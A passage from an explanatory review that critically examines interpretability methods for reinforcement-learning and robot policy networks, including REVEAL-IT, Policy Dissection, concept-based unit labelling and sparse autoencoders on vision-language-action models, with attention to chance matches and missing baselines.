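where c runs over the possible answers. Suppose the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 for a whole molecule. A selection that brings this down to 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.36, close to the minimum of 0.33. A selection that leaves the network undecided, at 0.5, has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Training shifts the scores towards selections of the better kind.

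Both teams tested their explainers on artificial graphs where the correct explanation was known. For one set, they attached 80 small house-shaped patterns to a random graph of 300 points. The label of each point depended on its position in a house, so a good explainer should pick out the lines of the house. PGExplainer did this more reliably than GNNExplainer and was up to 108 times faster.

The right answer is less clear with real data, even in a well-studied case. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on molecules that may cause mutations in bacteria, and counted it as a success when the method found a carbon ring together with certain nitrogen groups. Luo, Cheng and colleagues counted the ring as a mistake, because harmless molecules have it too. Chemists know far more about these molecules than anyone knows about the units of a policy network.

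### How REVEAL-IT uses an explainer

In an appendix to the October 2024 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues state that they train their explainer with PGExplainer's loss, but for a different purpose. They say the explainer should identify the policy updates that matter most, so that people can relate them to the agent's abilities, and should help check whether the predictor has learned how those abilities are connected to the learning process. The July version has a shorter appendix that lacks this passage.

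Luo, Cheng and colleagues used the known patterns only to score the finished explainer. Nobody has planted a known ability in a policy network, so Ao and colleagues instead record which units are active during evaluation. They use those units as the "ground truth" for the explainer, although an active unit isn't necessarily important.

PGExplainer would also be explaining a different network from the policy network that moves the robot. It finds the lines that a graph neural network relies on for its prediction, and in REVEAL-IT that network would read a record of weight updates. The predictor could learn that big updates in the last layer usually come before a big improvement. PGExplainer would then correctly highlight the last layer, even if the ability itself depended on small updates elsewhere.

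Another difficulty is that part of a graph can look very different from the graphs the network was trained on. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, showed that this affects the whole family of methods that includes GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. When they fed the selected parts of some molecules back into the network, it misclassified them. Those parts may have contained everything relevant, but the network had not been trained on such fragments.

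MixupExplainer restores ordinary surroundings to the important part of a graph by joining it to the unimportant part of another, randomly chosen graph, so that the combination looks like a normal graph. This improved the accuracy of the explanations by up to 35.5%.

The same problem could easily arise in REVEAL-IT. Real training produces updates throughout a policy network, so a graph with updates around a handful of units and zeros everywhere else would be unlike anything in the training data. Ao and colleagues describe MixupExplainer as similar to their own explainer, but they use a loss that Zhang and colleagues were trying to improve on.

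### Reading the diagram

The diagram has a row for each sub-task. The first three drawings in each row show the policy network's updates at successive stages of training, with blue circles for units and thicker lines for larger updates. The last drawing shows in red the units active during evaluation, together with the updates from that sub-task's training. Boxes mark the parts of the network that several sub-tasks share.

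To keep the drawing readable, Ao and colleagues show only eight of the actor's 256 units, the interconnected ones with the largest updates. A reader can't tell from the drawing whether the other 248 units changed almost as much.

After removing the lines with low importance, Ao and colleagues keep only the largest connected piece. Suppose that twelve lines remain, of which seven link eight units together and five are scattered around the network. The rule drops the five, even if one of them had the largest update of all. The reader then sees a single compact region, which is also what one would expect to see if the sub-skill had its own place in the network.

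The rule comes almost word for word from GNNExplainer, as does the reason for it, which is that the ground-truth explanations in all the datasets are connected. The house-shaped patterns are connected because Ying and colleagues built them that way. A diagram of a policy network ought to help us find out whether the parts of the network behind a sub-skill are connected too.

Activity is easier to define in some layers than in others. Ao and colleagues applied ReLU to the first and third layers to see which units were active, presumably those with an output above zero. If the second and fourth layers have no such function, their units have no natural "off" state. What each unit represents would also be arbitrary, because one could replace the second layer's 64 outputs with 64 different mixtures of them, adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, and get exactly the same behaviour.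 This mixing goes further than the rescaling in the previous section, which changed only a unit's brightness.

Ao and colleagues illustrate the shared parts with their two microwave sub-tasks, opening the microwave and taking an apple out of it. The boxes show a clear overlap, which they attribute to the microwave's location. They also see some similarity between taking out the apple and "put apple 1 on sinkbasin 1", since both involve the apple. The overlap is smaller for sub-tasks that have less in common.

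These readings are plausible, but the sub-tasks share more than knowledge. An agent that opens the microwave and then takes something out of it stands in the same spot and sees nearly the same image. Similar inputs tend to activate similar units, whatever those units do. The reading about location would have better support if the shared units responded to the microwave's position even when the rest of the scene changed.

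The agent may not need to know where the microwave is. In the setup that Shridhar and colleagues used, a command such as "go to microwave 1" calls a separate route planner, which has a map of the room and works out the movements. REVEAL-IT's agent uses commands like "go to safe 1", which suggests that it acts through the same planner. If so, it only needs to know that it should go to the microwave, and the overlap would have to reflect something other than knowledge of the microwave's location.

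### Results in ALFWorld

Ao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, as their baseline. PPO completed 4% of tasks on its own and 80% with REVEAL-IT, compared with 91% for humans. The best of the six other image-based agents they listed completed 22%. They concluded that REVEAL-IT substantially outperforms the state of the art.

This leaves out an important competitor, EMMA, which completed 82% of tasks. Four of those six agents are vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Their scores are identical to those that *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported a year earlier. The same table includes EMMA, the paper's own vision-language agent.

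| Agent | All tasks | Pick | Clean | Heat | Cool | Look | Pick two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4% | 1% | 5% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP | 22% | 50% | 26% | 23% | 6% | 17% | 0% |
| REVEAL-IT | 80% | 66% | 90% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| EMMA | 82% | 71% | 94% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 67% |

EMMA does better on every type of task except the last, but the differences are small. Yang and colleagues used 134 test tasks, on which a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the two agents perform about equally well.

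One possible reason for excluding EMMA is that it had more help in training. It learned by imitating a large language model that performed the same tasks in ALFWorld's text version. Ao and colleagues mention this kind of help, but they attribute it to the agents in their table, saying that REVEAL-IT, unlike them, does not need a language model's plans. That description fits EMMA much better than it fits, for example, InstructBLIP, the 22% agent, which Yang and colleagues trained on demonstrations from a rule-based expert.

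Matching EMMA without a language model would still be impressive, especially with such a small policy network. But the result doesn't establish that the explanations helped. REVEAL-IT differs from plain PPO in at least two ways. It breaks tasks into sub-tasks, and it chooses their order. An untrained agent rarely completes a whole ALFWorld task, so the sub-tasks alone could account for much of the improvement. PPO with the same sub-tasks in random order would be a fairer baseline, but the table doesn't include it.

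Another experiment comes closer to testing the explainer. When Ao and colleagues replaced their explainer with other graph explainers, the success rate fell to 64% with one and to 52% with MixupExplainer. If there were about 134 test tasks, these drops are too large to be explained by chance in which tasks were tested. But without repeated training runs, we don't know how much the success rate varies between runs.

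It is also unclear how the explainer could have such a large effect. In the published algorithm, the predictor's estimates determine which sub-tasks come next. The explainer splits up the graph at the end of each round, and no later step uses the result. If that is the whole algorithm, changing the explainer would change only the diagram, and the drop from 80% to 52% would have to come from variation between runs. More likely, the explainer influences the choice of sub-tasks in a way that the published algorithm omits. Interpreting the result would then depend heavily on what information the explainer provides.

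The order of practice looks sensible. At the start, when sub-tasks were chosen at random, "put" was the most common type, as expected, since most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere. "Look", "pick" and "find" then became much more frequent, and later declined as "clean", "heat" and "examine" became more common. Ao and colleagues conclude that the explainer has understood the agent's learning process, since an agent has to find an object before it can do anything else with it.

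But any method that favours tasks with recent progress would probably produce a similar order. An agent that can't pick up an egg makes no progress at heating eggs, so heating stays rare until picking up improves. The order reflects how household tasks depend on each other, and it would probably look much the same if the network stored its abilities in a different way.

### Results on simpler control tasks

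Ao and colleagues also tested REVEAL-IT on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. Most involve moving a simple body, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The paper's text lists PPO, SAC and DQN as the underlying algorithms, but the results are for PPO, A2C and PG (a basic policy-gradient method). DQN would have been an odd choice for these tasks because it requires a fixed list of actions, while the tasks involve applying continuous forces.

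Each cell below shows the score without REVEAL-IT and then with it. Higher is better, including for Reacher, where all the scores are negative.

| Task | PPO | A2C | PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,846 → 1,921 | 1,014 → 1,148 | 602 → 742 |
| Hopper | 2,250 → 2,105 | 631 → 742 | 2,489 → 2,254 |
| InvertedPendulum | 987 → 1,005 | 1,002 → 966 | 1,028 → 975 |
| Reacher | −10.3 → −11.3 | −27.0 → −28.5 | −15.7 → −13.2 |
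| Swimmer | 109 → 113 | 25 → 18 | 63 → 71 |
| Walker | 2,954 → 3,149 | 677 → 810 | 1,280 → 1,546 |

REVEAL-IT improved 11 of the 18 scores. If it made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 11 or more scores would still improve 24% of the time. However, the agents with REVEAL-IT trained for fewer steps (900,000 instead of a million with PPO and PG, and 800,000 with A2C), so even equal scores would be a modest gain in efficiency.

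Scores on HalfCheetah and Walker improved with all three algorithms, which may be a real effect. Scores on the other four tasks improved in only 5 of 12 cases, and A2C's score on Swimmer fell by 30%. Ao and colleagues report neither the spread of these scores nor the number of runs they represent. This is a serious gap, because scores on these tasks can differ a lot between runs that vary only in their random seed. Three of the InvertedPendulum scores are also above 1,000, the maximum in the usual version of the task, so the setup may have been non-standard.

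The results in these environments are too mixed to support the claim that REVEAL-IT "makes it easier for RL agents to learn" in them. The much larger ALFWorld result is a better reason to take the method seriously as a way of training agents.

### Did the explainer find the agent's abilities?

Ao and colleagues test the explanations more directly by calculating what share of the units highlighted by the explainer match those active when the agent succeeds at a task. If the two sets correspond, they argue, the explainer has identified the parts of the policy that provide the agent's essential abilities.

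Because the explainer was trained on active units, a high overlap shows only that it learned what its training rewarded. The overlap would measure importance only if the right answers came from another source, such as a test of which updates the agent can't do without.

The overlap also needs a comparison with chance. If 60% of all units are active during a successful task, an average of 60% of randomly picked units will be active too. Ao and colleagues report no such comparison, either for this test or for the boxes that mark shared parts.

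REVEAL-IT compares two explainers, one trained alongside the agent and the other trained beforehand on data from different sequences of sub-tasks in the same environment. The pre-trained explainer did worse. Ao and colleagues suggest that training needs differ between tasks, and that the pre-trained explainer's existing assumptions kept it from following the current agent.

The comparison shows that a trained explainer doesn't automatically produce a high overlap. But we would expect this result even if neither explainer had captured anything about abilities, because the one trained alongside the agent had learned from the activity of this agent's units, whereas the pre-trained one had to generalise from other training. The comparison also suggests a practical limitation, since an explainer that works well only for the agent it was trained with hasn't learned a general rule for recognising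 important updates.

Ao and colleagues also observe that the regions with large updates and the regions active in evaluation overlap more as training goes on. They take this as a sign that the explainer has understood the connection between training and evaluation. But updates tend to gather around active units anyway, as the previous section's gradient argument showed. The increase in overlap also has a simple explanation. The policy changes quickly early in training, so units that were active during an update may be inactive by the evaluation. Later, the policy settles down and the two sets of units converge.

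### What Ao and colleagues say about their contribution

Because their diagram builds on Harley's display, Ao and colleagues explain what REVEAL-IT adds. They say that training a policy involves millions of updates, too many for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from without something to pick out the important ones. They therefore consider the explainer essential to the diagram.

The diagram does need a filter, but it can then only be as trustworthy as the explainer that does the filtering. A person looking at eight units can't tell whether the explainer chose the wrong ones.

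Ao and colleagues also point out that REVEAL-IT doesn't require a causal model of the environment, as some other explanations of agents do. This is an advantage, because such a model would be very hard to build for a complex household. But causal models are used to work out what would happen if something were different. REVEAL-IT can't do that, even though they want its diagram to explain *why* an agent succeeds or fails.

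The most direct way to support that claim would be to change the network and test the agent again. One could restore the highlighted weights to their old values and see whether the agent can still open the microwave, then undo equally large updates elsewhere for comparison. Or one could disable the shared units and check whether performance drops on both microwave sub-tasks but not on unrelated ones. Ao and colleagues did neither, so their statement that the diagram confirms a mapping between abilities and parts of the policy goes beyond their evidence.

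Ao and colleagues also didn't test the diagram on people. The improvements in training came from a program that chose sub-tasks automatically, and its choices didn't depend on anyone looking at the diagram. They suggest that future work could translate what REVEAL-IT finds into ordinary language.

There seems to be no published replication or detailed critique of REVEAL-IT. In separate work, *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and Baraka (2025) developed a way to measure directly what human observers infer about how an agent is learning, starting with interviews with nine people. A similar experiment could show some people the REVEAL-IT diagram and others only the agent's behaviour or success rates, then ask both groups which sub-task the agent should practise next.

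## Matching units to movements and concepts

Showing which units are active explains a sub-skill only if people know what that activity means. Ao and colleagues inferred meanings from the names of the sub-tasks that shared units. A more direct method is to compare a unit's activation at each time step with something people can already describe, such as the agent's speed or the cards in its hand. A label chosen this way needs checking, because in a large network some unit will match almost anything by chance.

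### Policy Dissection

Electrically stimulating different parts of a primate's motor cortex produces different movements, so neuroscientists can map which part controls which movement. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) tried to map policy networks in the same way. They ran the trained agent for five episodes and recorded every unit's activation, along with measurements of the agent's movement, such as its speed and its yaw (the direction it faces). Their standard driving network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, which gave them 512 recordings to compare with each measurement.

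Li and colleagues assume that each measurement has one unit that drives it, and that this unit fluctuates at the same frequencies as the measurement. A robot's knee might bend twice a second while its heading drifts slowly, and the matching units should differ in the same way. To compare frequencies, they cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and apply a Fourier transform to each window, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The result is a spectrogram, which gives the strength of every frequency ω in every window d:

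SG(d, ω | x) = |STFT(d, ω | x)|²

Here x is the recording and STFT stands for short-time Fourier transform. The discrepancy between a unit z and a measurement s is the total difference between their spectrograms,

Dis(z, s) = Σ_d Σ_ω ‖SG(d, ω | z) − SG(d, ω | s)‖,

and the chosen unit m is the one with the smallest average discrepancy over the N = 5 episodes:

m = arg min_z (1/N) Σ Dis(z, s).

A spectrogram doesn't show exactly when each wave peaks. This is useful because a unit that causes a movement should peak slightly before it, and a step-by-step comparison would count that delay as a mismatch. But a unit that falls whenever the speed rises has the same spectrogram as one that rises with it, so finding the sign of the relationship requires another method.

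Li and colleagues get the sign from the phase, which is a wave's position in its cycle. They average the phase difference p between the unit and the measurement at one frequency, and calculate

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π.

If the two waves rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one peaks when the other is at its lowest, p is π and ρ is −1. To change the movement, they override the unit's normal output with a constant,

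v = cρ,

where c sets the strength. Holding the speed unit at v should make a car accelerate, and holding it at −v should make it brake.

Some behaviours need several units at once. Li and colleagues made a two-legged robot that had only learned to move forward do a backflip by stimulating the units they had matched to height, pitch and knee force. They chose by hand when to stop the stimulation so that the robot wouldn't keep flipping, according to an appendix to *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022).

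Some of the published formulas could give wrong results if used exactly as written. The discrepancy formula doesn't put network units and measurements on a common scale, so the best match for speed could depend on whether the speed is in metres per second or kilometres per hour. Averaging phase differences could also give the wrong sign. If the difference is 170° in one window and −170° in the next, the waves are almost opposite both times, but the average is 0 and ρ comes out as 1. The code may handle these cases better, and anyone who tried the stimulation would soon notice a wrong sign.

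### Driving and walking by stimulating units

The main test was a driving simulator. Li and colleagues trained agents on 50 maps with light traffic and no obstacles, then tested them on 20 new maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences watched the agent drive and could press keys to make it brake or change lanes. Each key stimulated the matching unit. These are the results for the PPO agent:

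| Who drives | Success rate | Collision cost | Steps of human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | none |
| Agent, with a person who can trigger units | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Agent, with a person who can take the wheel | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Person alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 406 |

Most of the rise from 0.75 to 0.95 probably comes from having a person there who can see trouble ahead. People who took over the steering in the ordinary way reached 0.92, and with only 20 test maps the difference between 0.92 and 0.95 means little. The units did make control very convenient, since a few key presses replaced about 30 steps of steering. That would be hard to explain if the units had nothing to do with speed or position on the road.

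Another test used a four-legged robot that had learned to walk on bumpy ground and couldn't sense obstacles. In a simulated forest, it travelled a distance of 6.55 on its own and 16.94 when a person steered it by stimulating its turning and speed units. A robot trained in the forest with a camera travelled 18.64. Some participants found the legged robot harder to control than the car. It could roll or flip forward if they told it to stop while it was walking down a slope. The effect of stimulating a "speed" unit therefore depends a lot on what the robot is doing.

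In a third experiment, a simple feedback controller, rather than a person, set the yaw unit's output based on how far a robot's heading was from its target. The robot followed the target about as precisely as it did with its normal command input, but responded slightly more slowly. This is good evidence that the unit controls turning. However, this robot had learned to follow turning commands, so its network already needed some way to carry such a command from input to output.

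### A best match always exists

The matching rule returns a unit for every measurement, however poor the match. If each unrelated unit had a 1% chance of looking like a good match over five episodes, and 512 such units were independent, the chance that at least one looked good would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹² = 99.4%. Real units aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a good match among hundreds of units is weak evidence by itself.

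The same problem affects a result about training. Li and colleagues plotted the discrepancy of their speed unit as the driving agent learned, and found that it fell as the success rate rose. They concluded that the unit gradually specialised in controlling speed. But they had chosen that unit because its discrepancy was the smallest at the end of training. They also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so even a small fall would span the full height of the plot.

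They use stimulation to answer the worry about chance. They argue that the driving experiment shows causation as well as correlation, since forcing the output of a unit that matched speed by coincidence shouldn't slow the car. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, because a unit that reliably brakes the car can affect its speed, however good the original match was.

The results don't show whether the matching was needed to find a useful movement. In a fully connected network, almost any unit can influence the actions. Li and colleagues usually set the stimulation strength, c, by trying different values and watching the agent, and they could also choose how long to stimulate and which other units to add. With so many choices, many different units might yield a useful movement. Spending the same effort tuning randomly chosen units would test this, but their results tables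 don't include that comparison. Stimulation may also force an output that the unit never produces by itself, in which case it shows what the unit could do rather than what it normally does.

A behaviour may not have a single matching unit. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a decision tree to predict each unit's output from the state, and treated each path through the tree as a behaviour. They measured how much more information the best unit has about a behaviour than the second-best unit. A score of 1 would mean one unit has all the information and the others have none. Fully connected networks scored 0.30 on simple control tasks and 0.18 on locomotion. So either several units share the information about a typical behaviour, or no unit has much of it.

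### Matching units to yes-or-no concepts

Speed and yaw vary continuously, but an agent may also need to detect things that are simply true or false, such as whether a spacecraft's leg is touching the ground. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, label units with concepts of this kind. People first write a list of simple concepts, each of which gives 1 or 0 for any state. A program then combines them:

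- A AND B is min(A, B)
- A OR B is max(A, B)
- NOT A is 1 − A

A unit counts as active if its activation is above zero. The program scores each combination by the Jaccard similarity,

J = (states where the unit is active and the concept is true) / (states where at least one of these holds).

If a unit is active in 95 states, the concept is true in 97, and both hold in 92, then J is 92 / (95 + 97 − 92) = 0.92. The program can't test every combination, so it repeatedly keeps the ten best and extends them, up to a length of five concepts. The combination with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

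One of the agents plays blackjack, where the player takes cards ("hit") or stops ("stick") and tries to get close to 21 without going over. The agent is a DQN with 64 units per layer. Unit 28 matches "the player's total is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a score of 0.92. Its output weights fit this label, at 0.371 for "stick" and 0.157 for "hit". When the player has 20 and the dealer shows a 9, the unit's activation is 2.044, which adds 0.76 to the estimated return for sticking and 0.32 to that for hitting. The difference of 0.44 favours sticking, which is the sensible choice with 20.

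To test whether the labels are faithful to the network, Jiang and colleagues changed the state so that the concept was no longer true. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, unit 28's activation fell to −1.030 and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. With an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, they moved the craft from the right of the landing pad to the left. This turned off a unit with strong connections to the left engine, and the agent fired the main engine instead.

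These tests support the labels as descriptions of when the units are active. They are much weaker evidence that the units caused the change in action. Lowering the total from 20 to 14 affects every unit that responds to the player's total, and an agent that had learned the game would hit on 14 regardless of unit 28's activity. A better test would keep the cards the same and force unit 28's activity to zero.

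Each score should also be compared with a baseline, the score that a unit active in every state would get on the same concept. Unit 6 has the label "the total is not 9, 10 or 11" and a score of 0.89, nearly as high as unit 28's. If all totals from 1 to 21 were equally common, an always-active unit would score 18/21 = 0.86 on unit 6's concept, because that concept is true most of the time, but only 0.24 on unit 28's. Unit 28's label is therefore much more informative.

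Searching through many formulas also produces matches by chance. Blackjack has 33 simple concepts (21 totals, ten dealer cards and two for whether the player has a usable ace), which give 1,056 pairs joined by AND or OR, and longer formulas add more. Some formula will fit a unit's quirks in any particular sample of states, so the best-scoring formula ought to be scored again on new states. Longer formulas fit better but are harder to read. The label for the spacecraft's engine unit combines position, tilt and sideways speed in five conditions, and I doubt many readers would recognise it as a concept.

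Jiang and colleagues also point out that people have to write the simple concepts by hand. The method can't find a concept that nobody put on the list.

### Naming what an agent sees

An agent that takes images as input has no ready-made list of totals and positions to draw concepts from. In a 2020 study of the video game CoinRun, researchers found labels by looking at the images. The player in CoinRun runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws, enemies and lava. The researchers trained an actor-critic agent with a convolutional network on randomly generated levels, then studied the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. A channel is one filter applied at every position in the image, so it is roughly equivalent to a unit.

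Instead of starting with the most active channels, the researchers asked which activations affected the critic's estimate of success. Write this estimate as F(a), where a is the list of the layer's activations. Their measure, known as attribution, is

a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα.

Each activation's attribution is its value multiplied by the average slope of F with respect to it as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). If the estimate is 0.95, and would be 0.60 with the whole layer at zero, the attributions add up to 0.35, with perhaps 0.40 from a coin and −0.05 from a buzzsaw. A strongly active channel that makes no difference to the estimate gets an attribution of zero.

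The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise thousands of these attributions as a few recurring patterns, or features. They labelled each feature by eye, using the patches of game images that activated it most strongly. Some labels were clear, such as "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle". Others were less clear, such as "agent or enemy moving right" and "left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

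To test the labels, they edited the network so that it ignored one feature. If v is the feature's direction in the layer, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v before the next layer receives them. Most features consisted almost entirely of one channel, so this was nearly the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero, a form of ablation. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels it failed for each reason:

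| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit made the agent about 34 times as likely to die on a buzzsaw and left its other abilities intact, which would be unlikely if the label were wrong. The other edit was less precise. It also increased failures from enemies moving right, from about 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can change direction.

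The labels were still incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did with visible buzzsaws. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect them. A diagram that marked only the "buzzsaw" feature could describe that feature correctly but would be wrong if it implied that nothing else in the network detects buzzsaws.

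Whether a feature gets a clear label depends on how the agent was trained and on who is judging. The researchers trained more agents, each on a set of between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged whether each feature was interpretable. On average, they accepted 20% of the features from agents trained on 100 levels and 84% from those trained on 100,000. They argue that an agent trained on few levels can memorise irrelevant background details, whereas varied levels force it to recognise objects. But the two judges disagreed widely about one of the 100-level agents, with one accepting 52.5% of its features and the other 8.75%.

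### Units with several meanings

One of the CoinRun features responded strongly to coins and to a small square in the top left corner of the screen that turns white when the player runs right at full speed. The network can use one feature for both because the square is always in the same place. The label "coin" therefore describes only part of what the feature responds to.

A leading explanation for units like this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it as a hypothesised mechanism. Two units are enough to show how it could work with three concepts:

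| What the agent sees | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 1 | 0 |
| Egg | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fridge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A ReLU unit in the next layer can detect the fridge with weights of −0.5 on unit 1 and −0.87 on unit 2. The fridge gives it a sum of about 1, while the microwave and the egg both give about −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. Similar units can detect the other two objects. The network can therefore distinguish all three, even though neither unit 1 nor unit 2 can be described in one word.

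If the egg and the fridge appear together, their activations add up to −1 and 0, and both detectors give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur at the same time. A node-link diagram represents superposition poorly because it shows each unit as a separate circle, while the meaning is in the combination of activations.

### Labelling units with words

Single units can have useful labels despite superposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found many such units in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, so most of the evidence from VLA models is about imitation rather than learning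 from rewards.

The language in these models offers a different way to label units. Part of each layer computes

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) w_i,

where f_i(x) is the activation of unit i and w_i is the list of its outgoing weights. Häon and colleagues work out which words w_i would make more likely if the model were writing text. In the vision-language model underlying one of their robot models, for example, a unit's top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The label comes from the weights alone, so it needs no recordings of the robot.

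To test the labels, the researchers chose groups of 10 or 20 units associated with a word such as "fast" or "slow" and held them at a fixed activation. In simulation, stimulating the "fast" groups moved the arm 27.73% further on average than stimulating the "slow" groups. When a real robot arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, stimulating the "low" units produced the lowest path. In a second task, the robot carried out only the unaltered model's actions while the researchers recorded what the stimulated model would have done. Stimulating the "slow" units produced the smallest of these recorded movements. In these robot tasks, the "high" and "fast" units made little difference.

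Häon and colleagues also stimulated random units on the real robot, a comparison missing from the Policy Dissection results. This had little effect, so the "low" and "slow" results probably weren't just a consequence of disturbing the network. But Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, had less success with the method on a robot that could approach either red or yellow chips. Stimulating the directions associated with "red" or "yellow" gave results that overlapped with those for random directions, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The difference between the two studies could be because moving slowly is a simpler change than picking out a particular object.

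### Replacing units with features

If concepts are combinations of activations, researchers can try to find the combinations and label those instead. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = b′ + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here f_i(x) measures how strongly feature i is present, d_i is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

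‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the example with two units, a good autoencoder would find three features. It would turn the activations −0.5 and −0.87 into 0, 0 and 1, and a person could label the third feature "fridge". Some versions directly limit how many features can be active. The one in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest at each step.

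Features would make for a larger diagram, not a smaller one. For OpenVLA, a VLA model with seven billion weights, Jin and colleagues split each layer's 4,096 activations into 32,768 features. They then needed a way to find the few that matter, and compared several. One rule picked the features with the highest average activation. Another picked features that changed sharply at key moments in the movement, such as a grasp or a release. They set the chosen features to zero one at a time and measured how often the robot succeeded. The table compares a late layer of OpenVLA with the first layer of the part of another model, π0.5, that produces its movements:

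| Feature set to zero | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Random | 68.7% | 95.7% |
| Highest average activation | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Sharpest change at key moments | 48.8% | 0.0% |

In the OpenVLA column, the brightest features mattered far less than the ones with the best timing, so a diagram that marks the brightest parts of a network could mislead. In π0.5, the brightest features were essential, but so were the others, and the robot failed so completely that little can be learned from the result about what any of them mean. Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

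Amplifying a feature could also change how a robot moved. Amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and amplifying another raised a bowl by 6.1 cm in a different task. The robot still succeeded every time. But the second feature came from a random sample included for comparison, so a large effect doesn't show that the selection rule found something special.

A sparse autoencoder can also miss information the agent needs to act. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet when Jin and colleagues replaced the original activations with it, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors shifted the chosen actions and built up over time, until the robot typically stalled. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent in a rule-learning game, trains its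 autoencoder to predict the agent's action preferences as well as its activations. This should help the features retain more of that information.

The most careful labels so far come from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and compare each feature with all of them using two measures:

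- precision, the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is true
- recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires

If a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes, and the gripper closes 1,000 times in all, the label "gripper about to close" has a precision of 95% and a recall of 19%. Its Jaccard score is only 0.19, even though the label is nearly always right when the feature fires. Ahmed and colleagues set a minimum for both precision and recall, and keep a label only if it passes again on episodes that weren't used to choose it, which removes many chance matches.

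Under these rules, many of OpenVLA's features yielded lasting labels, but none of its individual units or random directions did. Ahmed and colleagues then held single features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features held at the same strength didn't steer the arm. This evidence is better than Policy Dissection's because it combines a fixed rule for choosing labels, a check on new episodes and a comparison with random stimulation.

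Labels like these can distinguish failures that look identical to an observer. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the robot may have located the bowl incorrectly or started the closing movement too early. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failure to closing too early if the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not.

Researchers still dispute how many features have a general meaning. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes, as if the model had memorised them. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low figures to the method, which averaged all of a moment's activations into one list before looking for features and relied on people to name the features by inspection.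 Their own analysis found general features in larger numbers, but a feature that fails their test may still matter to the robot, and its role remains unknown.

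## Finding the parts that tasks share

A label describes what one unit responds to, but a sub-skill should be useful in more than one sub-task. REVEAL-IT's diagram puts boxes around units that several sub-tasks share, as a sign of a common ability. Overlaps are easy to find, though, because any two sets of units from a small network will often share members.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

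Suppose a diagram highlights 8 of a layer's 64 units at random for each of two sub-tasks. Each unit highlighted for one sub-task has an 8/64 chance of being highlighted for the other, so the expected overlap is 8 × 8/64 = 1 unit.

For there to be no overlap, the 8 units of the second sub-task must all come from the 56 that the first one left unmarked. The first pick does so with a probability of 56/64, the next with 55/63, and so on:

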